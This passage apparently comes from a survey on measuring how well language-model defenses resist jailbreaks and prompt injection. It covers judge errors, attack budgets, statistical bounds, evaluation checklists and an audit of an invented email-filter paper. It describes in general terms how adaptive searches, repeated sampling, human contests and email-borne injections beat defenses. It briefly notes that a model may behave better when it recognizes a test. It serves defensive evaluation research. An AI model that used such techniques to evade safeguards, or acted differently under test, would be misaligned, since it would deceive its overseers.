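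Niloy and Rahaman scored their four defenses with only the faulty rule. The best one, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that drop could come from a change in how the model words its refusals.

### Repairs and their costs

Reading the successful attacks is the most direct way to correct the judge's errors, and it takes little time if the tester only wants to show that a defense can fail. Nasr and colleagues did this for all their attacks, and they warn that safety classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Measuring the success rate accurately takes far more reading, including a sample of the answers the judge labeled harmless, because the successes alone don't show which harmful answers the judge missed.

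Human raters also need a definition of harm. Schwinn and colleagues told theirs to count an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Someone estimating real danger would count only answers whose instructions would work. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.69 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect).

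Testers who can't read everything can label a sample and correct the ASR. If a share $\hat p$ of the flagged answers in the sample is really harmful, and a behavior $z$ has $K_z$ flagged answers, the corrected rate over $B$ behaviors is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\Big[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_z}\Big].$$

With $\hat p=0.3$, a behavior with one flagged answer counts as 0.3 of a success, and one with five counts as 0.83. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent and equally common for every behavior. If the judge always misreads answers to one request, five flagged answers are no stronger evidence than one. After applying this correction, IHO's designers still found a clear advantage over the untrained attack.

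Using a second judge takes little more than computing time, and it can reveal that an attack has learned to exploit quirks of the judge used to train it. On the 40 behaviors held out from training, StrongREJECT put IHO's success rate against Circuit Breakers at 72%, compared with 25% for the untrained attack. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 60% and 50%. IHO's designers say the improvement mostly persists, which is true across their models, but on this defense the lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 10. Part of the lead may have been specific to StrongREJECT, or the HarmBench classifier may have counted too many of the untrained attack's failures as successes. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because Schwinn and colleagues found behaviors on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

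Raising the threshold removes many doubtful successes without extra labor. In the IHO experiments, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the untrained attack's success rate against Circuit Breakers from 83% to 32%, though human reading suggests that even 32% was too high. A strict threshold also discards some harmful answers, which favors the defense, so a defense paper that uses one should also report the success rate at a looser threshold. No threshold helps with some judges. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 0.5.

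Severity scores report how harmful the answers were, which avoids the threshold. They would have made Niloy and Rahaman's result easier to interpret, since Phi-4 rated 29.1% of all answers at least partly harmful but only 2.6% fully harmful. An average score can hide the same difference, because many mild answers may add up to as much as a few dangerous ones, so it is safer to report how many answers fall at each level.

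Schwinn and colleagues also offer a reduced benchmark of the 41 behaviors that judges assess most accurately. Judges' average accuracy rises on this set, but still only to 70%, and the set leaves out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognize.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target system and each attack. This addresses unequal errors most directly, but it requires many human labels. A paper that tests six defenses against four attacks and labels 100 answers for each combination needs 2,400.

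## Attack budgets and worst-case reporting

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attack budget, meaning the queries, computation, time or human effort that the attacker may spend. Testers who count scenarios instead of attempts can do it in two ways:

- Success within $k$ attempts: the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first $k$ attempts worked. Many papers write this as ASR@k.
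- Worst-case success: the share of scenarios in which at least one of several different attacks worked.

A defense can hold success per attempt below 1% and still fail in almost every scenario.

### From one attempt to many

The formula for a crowd of attackers, $1-(1-p)^k$, also gives the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds when each succeeds with probability $p$.

The human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran provides measured values for $p$. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON, which compares an agent's real run with a second run. The table applies the formula to longer series of attempts at those rates.

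| Independent attempts | Without MELON | With MELON |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 90% | 8% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 33% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 87% |

An attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, which is about 9 without MELON and 250 with it. Making 250 attempts is a real obstacle for someone typing by hand, but a small one for a program or a crowd.

An attacker can sometimes succeed just by repeating a request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent unchanged harmful requests several times, using the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running open models. A judge model rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests, while the researchers' own informal reading put the share at 42%. They leave open whether the model suppresses harmful answers only most of the time, or whether more sampling produces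 more incoherent answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

### When the formula misleads

The formula needs a value of $p$ that describes the system, but a contest's success rate also depends on who entered. In another of the contest's scenarios, 9.3% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and 23.8% worked when the filter PromptGuard protected it. As with Spotlighting, the difference probably comes from who submitted which attacks, because a filter that only blocks text can't make the same text more likely to succeed.

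Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced people may account for most submissions, so the mix of participants can change the success rate considerably. Suppose that skilled participants succeed 40% of the time and beginners 1% of the time. If skilled participants write 20% of the submissions for the undefended system and 60% for the defended one, the success rates are about 9% and 24%, even if the defense has no effect.

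The same problem affects the MELON figures, but they are more believable because the rate fell in five of the six model settings tested. Testers could separate the participants' skill from the defense's robustness by randomly assigning participants to the defended and undefended versions and giving everyone the same number of attempts.

The formula also fails when scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed across a benchmark. If every scenario has a 5% chance of breaking per attempt, 50 attempts on each will break about 92% of them. If 5% of the scenarios always break and the rest never do, 50 attempts on each will break only 5%.

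*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats $p$ as a quantity that varies, and describes it with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

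where $B$ is the beta function. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=19$, the average chance per attempt is again 5%, and the formula simplifies to $N/(19+N)$. Fifty attempts then break about 72% of scenarios.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that rely on many samples, allowed 100 attempts per behavior, and success was still rising at the end. The researchers tried to predict the results of a larger budget with a beta model. Because many behaviors had survived all 100 attempts, they had to add a group that never breaks, and the model still fitted badly. Some behaviors broke on nearly every attempt and a long tail broke rarely, and a single beta curve could not represent this two-peaked pattern. Predicting success far beyond the tested budget is therefore risky.

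Differences in difficulty make the simple formula overstate an attacker's chances, while learning makes it understate them. Jain and colleagues measured the effect of learning in three scenarios of their benchmark by comparing an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies with one that couldn't. Both had 15 attempts per battle. The attacker with memory won 13 of 36 battles, and the one without won none.

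### Success at every budget

Plotting attack success against budget avoids having to choose a single value of $k$. Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. Each attacker-defender pair fought five battles per scenario, 945 in all. A battle ended at the first successful attack or after 15 rounds. The table shows the share of battles that each defender had lost by a given round.

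| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

Across all three defenders, attackers won 0.3% of battles in the first round. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would win 4.7% of battles, but attackers had won 11.4% by round 15. Success rates were still rising at that point, where the researchers had chosen to stop to limit computation. A battle took less than seven minutes on average, so the budget was small.

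Opus did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 after 10 rounds and slightly better after 15. These differences are too small to mean much, but the ranking of two attacks or defenses can really depend on when the tester stops. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that two attacks switched rank when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

An attacker's success rate also depends on whether the defender can see earlier attempts. In the main experiment, every attempt started a new conversation. When Jain and colleagues let the defender see earlier attempts in a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. It was 14.8% when the attacker's instructions took the defender's memory into account. Fifteen attempts in separate conversations therefore give an attacker a better chance than fifteen in one conversation, and researchers should report which they allowed.

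#### Estimating the curve from a pool of attempts

A tester who has already collected many attempts can compute the whole curve without running new ones. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, the paper that introduced the IHO attack, does this for each harmful behavior. If $k$ of $m$ collected attempts succeeded, the chance that $n$ attempts drawn at random from the pool include at least one success is

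$$1-\binom{m-k}{n}\Big/\binom{m}{n}.$$

The obvious alternative, putting the observed rate $k/m$ into the formula for independent attempts, gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose that 1 of 10 attempts worked and the tester wants the success rate for 5 attempts. Half of all possible selections of 5 include the successful one, so the estimate is 50%, whereas $1-(1-0.1)^5$ gives 41%. The formula's estimates are low because $1-(1-p)^n$ rises more slowly as $p$ grows, so random errors in the estimated $p$ lower the result more than they raise it.

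The estimator only works for budgets up to the number of attempts in the pool, and it gives zero for all of them if no attempt succeeded. It also does not account for the order of attempts, which is appropriate for an attacker that writes each prompt separately, as IHO does after training, but not for one that learns from each reply.

The curve also shows how quickly an attack works, which a single ASR at the full budget can't. In an example from the IHO paper, an attack with a 1% chance per attempt of producing an answer just above the judge's threshold has an ASR of 14.8% with 16 attempts and over 99.9% with 1,024. A judge's false alarms add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one in a set of 512 more than 99% of the time.

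#### Median queries and the plateau

Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries their search attack needed before its first success on two of their base models. They limited the attack to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 14 | 38 |
| MELON | 20 | 110 |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 45 |
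| Model Armor | 22 | 76 |
| Protect AI | 30 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 46 | 82 |

These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort for defenses that held up more often. On GPT-5 Mini, the search beat Spotlighting in 47% of scenarios, fewer than half, so the median over all scenarios is more than 800 queries, not 73.5. With Prompt Sandwiching, the median fell from 58 queries to 38, possibly only because the search succeeded in fewer scenarios. If the scenarios where it no longer succeeded were the slow ones, the median would fall even if the attack were no faster in the others.

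Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel attempts than in additional sequential steps. If one run of 200 queries breaks a scenario half the time, four independent runs will break it about 94% of the time, while a single run of 800 queries may stay stuck. A report of an 800-query budget is therefore incomplete unless it gives the number of restarts.

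### The best of several attacks

Different attacks tend to break different scenarios, so the average for each attack can hide how much of the system is vulnerable. Here are three invented attacks on ten scenarios:

| Attack | Scenarios broken | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 40% |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 30% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 9 | 90% |

A paper that reported the average of the three attacks would give 37%, and one that reported the best attack would give 40%. An attacker who can try all three breaks nine scenarios out of ten. If $z_{s,a}$ is 1 when attack $a$ breaks scenario $s$ and 0 otherwise, the worst-case rate over $S$ scenarios is

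$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\max_a z_{s,a}.$$

The worst-case attack success rate (ASR) counts a scenario as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. It is never lower than the ASR of the best single attack, and it equals the sum of the separate ASRs if no two attacks succeed on the same scenario.

Jain and colleagues' results for each scenario show how much this can change a real figure. In each scenario, each defender fought five battles against each of three attackers.

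| Defender | Battles lost | Scenarios broken by the best single attacker | Scenarios broken by any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 7 of 21 (33%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 8 of 21 (38%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8% | 9 of 21 (43%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

For Opus, the same experiment gives an ASR of 0% over first attempts, 7.9% over battles, and 33% over scenarios. Most of the increase comes from repeating the battles. The weaker attackers added no successful scenarios against Opus and three against Gemini.

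Jain and colleagues emphasize another measure, the number of different texts that won a battle. The three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best one alone, but they also fought three times as many battles. No two winning texts were identical, so the combined count is just the sum of the three attackers' wins. The best attacker would probably have found more than the group did if it had fought all the battles itself. To show that variety helps, a tester has to give the single attacker the same total budget as the group.

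### What zero successes prove

Many defense papers report that no attack worked. If each attempt has probability $p$ of succeeding, $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound,

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses all of them may still fail up to 0.57% of the time. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the attacker without a memory won none of 36 battles, so its true win rate could be as high as 9.6%.

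Some software reports no uncertainty when every result is a failure. It uses a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, so every new sample also contains only failures. *Depth, Not Breadth* notes that one of its own intervals, from 0% to 0%, was produced this way, and that the exact upper bound was 3.6%.

A low bound on the success rate of one attempt may not be reassuring when an attacker can make many. If each attempt succeeds 0.57% of the time, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the per-attempt success rate $p$ has to be about 0.01% or less, and a tester would need roughly 29,000 independent attempts without a single success to show this.

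The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones tested. AgentDojo's ready-made attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini in the 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate. Their search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. The 3.7% bound is correct for that one template, but the search looked for texts unlike it.

#### Kaur's bound

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the security company APIsec, asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the system fails at an unacceptable rate $p$, and that it fails at a lower, acceptable rate $rp$. After $n$ clean trials, the odds in favor of the unacceptable rate change by the factor

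$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

A factor of 1 means that the result taught us nothing. With $p=0.1\%$, $r=0.5$ and 520 clean prompts, it is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the unacceptable one a 44% chance. To reduce the odds to a fraction $\tau$ of what they were, the tester needs approximately

$$n\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p(1-r)}$$

trials. The table shows the number for $r=0.5$.

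| Unacceptable failure rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to cut them tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

If nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, a test that finds no failures can't halve the odds of any failure rate below about 0.0014%. Kaur uses this reasoning to defend benchmarks as well as criticize them, because 520 prompts without a failure are good evidence against a failure rate of 1%.

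The bound has several assumptions:

- The trials are roughly independent. Benchmark prompts often come in families of similar wording. If the families have ten members and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.
- The scoring rule stays fixed. A more sensitive judge detects more failures, which raises $p$ and makes a clean result more informative.
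- The tester has chosen $r$. Distinguishing a failure rate from one that is only 10% lower takes about five times as many trials as distinguishing it from one half as large.
- There is a limit on the number of trials anyone can run.

Kaur also points out a problem with the unit of counting in Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic reported that the model gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five answers per prompt, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The published numbers are therefore enough to estimate the rate of harmful answers per prompt (a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%) but not per answer.

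For adaptive attacks, the trial is the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting over with a different person or random seed. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unacceptable system and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds by

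$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign is equally likely to succeed against both kinds of system, its failure provides no evidence. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a published attack.

A weak attack has a $q_1$ near zero, so its failure barely changes the odds, however many scenarios the tester runs. The tester can estimate $q_1$ with a positive control, running the same campaign with the same budget on a system known to be vulnerable.

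Even a strong campaign that fails may not be enough to show that a defense is robust, because other defenses have often been broken. Suppose that someone who has read about the twelve broken defenses thinks a new one is 95% likely to be breakable. With the values above, one failed campaign lowers this to about 68%. This is a reason for several independent teams to attack the defense, although a better estimate would need a more representative sample of defenses than those twelve.

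Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the failure rates in the examples are assumptions. $q_0$ is especially hard to estimate because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a clean result is also weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

### How much should the attacker be allowed to spend?

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computation. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take too much computation, as with a good cipher, which nobody can break with existing computers. But they don't think a defense deserves the same credit if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours.

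Each bit added to a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it, and 128-bit keys are common. MELON's effect on human submissions, a factor of about 28, is equivalent to adding fewer than five bits.

A generous budget also helps compensate for the weaknesses of today's attacks. The best search a researcher can run this year may be routine next year, while the claim in the defense paper stays the same. An attacker may also need to discover a successful attack only once. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 winning sequences of attack texts three times each. The replays worked 67.2% of the time against the model each sequence had originally beaten but only 11.8% of the time against the other models, so stored attacks are mostly useful against the same target.

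The argument for limiting attack budgets is that real attackers have limits too. The IHO paper lists efficiency as one property of a good attack, including the resources needed to train the attacker, query the target and judge the answers. The attack's designers ran into a limit when OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, although they had a research grant for this kind of testing. They then moved to another company's model.

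A defense that increases the number of attempts an attacker needs can therefore be valuable when the provider also suspends suspicious accounts. If a provider closes each account after 20 attempts, and attempts against MELON succeed 0.4% of the time, an attacker would need about 13 accounts on average, compared with one or two without the defense. An attacker who emails 10,000 strangers just once each, with an injection planted in the email, would succeed about 40 times, compared with 1,110 without the defense. For this attacker, success per attempt is the right measure, and a worst-case figure would leave out nearly all of the benefit.

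An adaptive test is still needed to show whether MELON really makes attacks harder, because the contest participants didn't know it was there. The search attack needed a median of 20 queries to beat MELON, compared with 13 against the same base model without a defense. The contest and search results come from different scenarios and use different ways of counting, so they don't give a precise ratio, but the factor of 28 measured with uninformed people may almost disappear for an automated attack.

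The dispute is partly about what a paper claims. A single successful attack, however expensive, refutes the claim that no attacker can break a defense. Expensive successful attacks don't refute the claim that a defense makes attacks 28 times more expensive, but whoever makes that claim has to specify the attacker, measure the cost with attacks adapted to the defense, and expect the number to fall as attacks improve. Most of the papers that Nasr and colleagues examined had reported near-zero attack success rates rather than costs, so it was fair to test their claims with a large attack budget.

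## Checklists for testing a defense

Researchers have turned much of this advice into checklists and protocols that defenders can apply to their own work and reviewers can apply to papers. The five most important sets of recommendations are each incomplete. The oldest was written for image classifiers in 2019 and the newest for tool-using agents in 2026.

### Rules inherited from image classifiers

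*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists 25 items, and the first is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Its authors think a mistake on any of the first nine can invalidate a paper's whole claim. Those nine include stating a threat model, adapting the attacks to the defense and reporting accuracy on unaltered images. The other 16 apply only to some defenses.

The checklists assume an attacker who knows everything about the defense, except perhaps a small secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Data Sentinel's random key seems to meet both conditions, but the defense failed because the attack didn't need the key. The nine authors see no justification for testing only against attackers who don't know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in 2017 to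 show how weak some detectors were. They now regret not making that purpose clear and discourage others from citing the study to justify such tests.

Several items help a tester notice that the attack itself is broken:

- Double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the original attack stopped too early.
- If the defense uses randomness, fix the random choices first. An attack that still fails probably has a bug.
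- Try any new attack on a defense already known to be weak, or on one built to be weak.
- Remove the protective parts of the defense and check that the attack beats what is left.

These checks work for text with little change, but others are harder to transfer. The nine authors expect attacks that use gradients to beat attacks that don't, and they treat the opposite result as strong evidence that the defense is hiding its gradients. On language models, an attack without gradients can win even when there is no defense. For example, the black-box attack IHO beat the gradient attack GCG on an undefended Llama-3-8B. The checks based on image distortion also have no obvious counterpart for text, because jailbreaks have no agreed limit on how much the text may change.

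The nine authors call their items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could satisfy all of them, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses at the time, did not. Tramèr and colleagues supported the first half of this a year later, when they broke thirteen defenses, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests. They suspect that earlier attack papers were partly responsible, because they usually showed only the final, successful attack and not how anyone had found it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore describe their own procedure for each defense:

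1. Read the paper and then the source code, and write down reasons why the defense might still be vulnerable.
2. Test these guesses with small experiments.
3. Write a loss that is easy to optimize and whose higher values always mean a stronger attack, then choose a method to optimize it.
4. Use what the attempt revealed to improve the attack, and repeat.

They start with the simplest attack on the complete defense and add complexity only when it fails, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose. They also found that many defenses combining a new idea with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, which is a good reason to test the parts separately. The procedure suits language models well, but it depends on the tester's judgment, so a reviewer can't use it as a simple checklist. It also has no rules for measuring utility or combining the results of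 several attacks.

### Rules for language models and agents

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons from breaking twelve defenses: small static tests mislead, automated attacks are useful but miss some weaknesses, people still find attacks that programs don't, and automated judges make mistakes. They add that defenses whose main evidence is a near-zero attack success rate (ASR) on a public benchmark are often among the easiest to break. In their view, an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

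They conclude that testing these defenses is more like ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for each target, than like research on image classifiers. They therefore want designers to release simple defenses that people can easily query. Their lessons don't cover when to stop testing, or utility, although they measured it themselves.

Narisetty and colleagues adapt the standard to agents protected by rules outside the model. Their attacker controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows the whole design and can optimize against it, but can't change the model's weights or the program that enforces the rules. They want independent testers to run the same protocol on many of these systems, using several models and both black-box and white-box attacks. The protocol also counts the system's requests for user approval.

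Their own test covered only Progent and fell well short of this. They also claim in their abstract that every defense of this kind has faced only static benchmarks. But they are more careful later in the paper, noting that Progent's designers built adaptive attacks against it and that AgentDyn retested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks.

The British government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) addresses companies that build the most capable models. It concerns misuse by users, so it fits jailbreaks better than prompt injections. The institute recommends five steps:

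1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer assumes.
2. List the safeguards. Some limit what the system will do, some keep bad actors from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as attacks by human testers, automated attacks and static tests, and have outsiders either collect or assess it.
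4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, write down why, and consider publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

The principles come with a template of specific questions. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* added an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's safeguards are sufficient. The other four sets of recommendations include nothing like the retests because they mostly treat a defense as fixed and described once in a paper. However, the institute accepts static tests as one kind of evidence, whereas the 2019 checklist describes attacks that ignore the defense as "of very limited utility".

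### What each one leaves out

The table compares the five checklists. The entries for the AI Security Institute come from its summary of the principles, and the full document gives more detail about each kind of evidence. The entries for Narisetty and colleagues combine their threat model and protocol with what they did in their own test.

| | *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* | Tramèr and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | Narisetty and colleagues | AI Security Institute |
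|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knowledge | Everything except a replaceable secret | White-box, as each defense claimed | Full design, also for human testers | Full design, including the rules | Developer states its assumptions |
| Adaptation | Required | Required, starting from paper and code | Required | Required | Not in summary |
| Budget | Until doubling the steps no longer helps | Enough steps and restarts | Large, with no stopping rule | Three runs of one template | Not in summary |
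| Human testing | Omitted | Omitted | Recommended, starting with the designers | Template written by hand | Recommended, partly by outsiders |
| Judge | Omitted | Omitted | Successes checked by hand | AgentDojo's program | Not in summary |
| Utility | Accuracy without attack, at several rejection thresholds | Omitted | Omitted from the lessons, but measured | Tasks completed and approvals requested | Not in summary |
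| Worst-case reporting | Best attack for each image | Omitted | Strongest attack, no formula | Average over runs | Not in summary |
| Code | Code, trained model and a one-line script | Attack code published | Code and an easy way to query the defense | Open-weight model used | Redacted justification |

The 2019 checklist could safely omit a judge and human attackers because tests on images rarely needed them. Tests of language models need both, so that checklist is no longer enough by itself. Someone who followed only the four lessons from 2025 could break a filter without noticing that it also blocks half of the user's mail. None of the five checklists gives a budget large enough for language models. The doubling test comes closest, though a tester should combine it with restarts.

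### Can anyone meet the standard?

Rando and colleagues doubt that researchers can currently measure robustness this rigorously for language models, because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than they were for images. They list seven obstacles and find that six apply to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. One of the six is that defenders have no principled methods to build on. Some image defenses come with mathematical proofs of robustness, which are possible because the attacker may change the pixels only slightly. Text attacks have no such limit and harm has no formal definition, so nearly all the evidence for a defense has to come from failed attacks. Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

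Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. Some researchers think the difficulty is a good sign, because the field has moved from toy problems to real attackers. Rando and colleagues see value in studying real attacks when the potential harm is clear, but they argue that researchers who can't solve small, precisely stated problems have little hope of solving vague ones.

Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard even to define what a chatbot must never do, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They are replying to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image classification, since a chatbot only has to avoid certain content altogether, while a classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat.

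A third view is that several layers of safeguards may reduce failures enough, even if no single layer is secure. Rando and colleagues accept that layering has protected users, but they worry that complicated, secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them. The argument for layering is strong for a company that wants to reduce harm, and the AI Security Institute's steps suit layered systems well. But the argument doesn't support a researcher's claim that one particular layer is robust.

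Rando and colleagues see hardly any progress against the strongest attacks, though they agree with many others that new models may be harder to attack than old ones on average. A rare successful attack will matter more as models become more capable.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes similar complaints and proposes breaking the problem into parts that researchers can measure. A test could cover one narrow kind of misbehavior, such as using slurs, which a program can detect more reliably than harm in general. Researchers could also train a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a certain hidden text. Because such a text exists, an attack that doesn't find one has certainly failed, and researchers can tell without a judge.

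They also want academics to work mainly on open models, since companies change proprietary ones without notice. Where proprietary models matter, companies could give researchers access to versions that stay fixed for a guaranteed period. Reviewers should discourage attacks without public code, and public leaderboards should make results comparable.

Schwinn and his coauthors acknowledge that simple tests can miss real threats. For example, people found that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past most leading models, which automated attacks had missed. StruQ and SecAlign show the same risk for defenses, since both had looked strong in tests built around one fixed phrase. Simple objectives therefore seem better for comparing attack algorithms than for certifying defenses.

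By contrast, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that a single attack success rate (ASR) leaves out too much, such as whether an attack works again on the next run. They propose 14 measures: seven for attacks, three for defenses and four for judges. More measures give a fuller picture of a defense, but each one adds another way for two teams' tests to differ.

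Nasr and colleagues want the strongest attackers available, including people, and accept that the results will be hard to compare. Schwinn and his coauthors had predicted that researchers would rarely retest language-model defenses the way they had retested image defenses, because few would have the resources. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses in one study. But their team included researchers from three large AI developers, so the prediction may still hold for most university groups.

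The two camps overlap, since Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both the pessimistic position paper and the study of the twelve defenses. The two papers are consistent because researchers can still break defenses despite the vague definitions, while Rando and colleagues consider showing that a defense holds to be out of reach. A defense paper can still meet a more modest standard if it reports exactly how hard its authors and others tried to break the defense, and claims no more than that.

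### An audit of an invented paper

Suppose a paper introduces a filter that screens emails before an AI assistant reads them. Its designers trained a small classifier on known injections and placed it in front of a commercial model. They ran AgentDojo's ready-made attack on all 629 security test cases. Six attacks worked with the filter, compared with 25 (4%) without it. The abstract reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% and claims the filter "prevents prompt injection". The filter wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary emails. The designers offer their code on request.

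The paper satisfies one item of the combined list, satisfies two in part and fails five.

1. *Attacker knowledge: fails.* The paper has no threat model, so a reader can't tell what would count as a refutation. The designers should assume an attacker who has read the paper and has the filter's weights. Black-box access to the commercial model is acceptable, since its weights are private.

2. *Adaptation: fails.* The ready-made attack is older than the filter. Following Tramèr and colleagues, the designers should first write down how their own filter could fail. It learned from texts that look like attacks, so an injection that reads like an ordinary office note might get through. It also checks each email separately, so it might miss an instruction spread over two. They should then run a search that receives the filter's score.

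3. *Budget: fails.* Each case got one attempt. The designers could choose 80 scenarios and run four separate searches of 200 queries on each, which comes to 64,000 runs of the agent. They need as many again without the filter, to show that the attack works when nothing stops it. This control is essential here, because an attack that succeeds 4% of the time can't reveal more than a four-point benefit. Doubling the budget on a few scenarios would show whether the success rate is still rising.

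4. *Human testing: fails.* Nobody tried to beat the filter by hand. A contest would be too expensive for most groups, but the designers could spend a few days on it themselves and put up a page where others can try, with a full description of the filter.

5. *Judge: passes.* AgentDojo's program checks whether the harmful action happened. The designers should still read the logs of the successful attacks and some of the failures, in case the agent did harm in a way that the program doesn't check.

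6. *Utility: passes in part.* The designers measured false alarms per email but not whether the assistant still does its work. A task that needs six emails would get all of them only $0.98^6\approx 89\%$ of the time. They should report how many of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks the agent completes with and without the filter, and repeat this at several thresholds, since a stricter filter blocks more attacks and more mail.

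7. *Worst-case reporting: fails.* The 1% is the result of a single template. Once the designers have results from the template, the search and people, they should count a scenario as broken if any of the three succeeded.

8. *Code: passes in part.* The designers should publish the code, the exact trained filter that they tested and a short script that runs the complete defense on one email. For the study of the 2018 ICLR defenses, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as they did evaluating them.

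A company that used this filter would also need a schedule for retesting, the AI Security Institute's fourth step. The paper supports only the claim that the filter reduced the number of successful attacks using one public template from 25 to 6. That may help against careless attackers, but it falls far short of preventing prompt injection.

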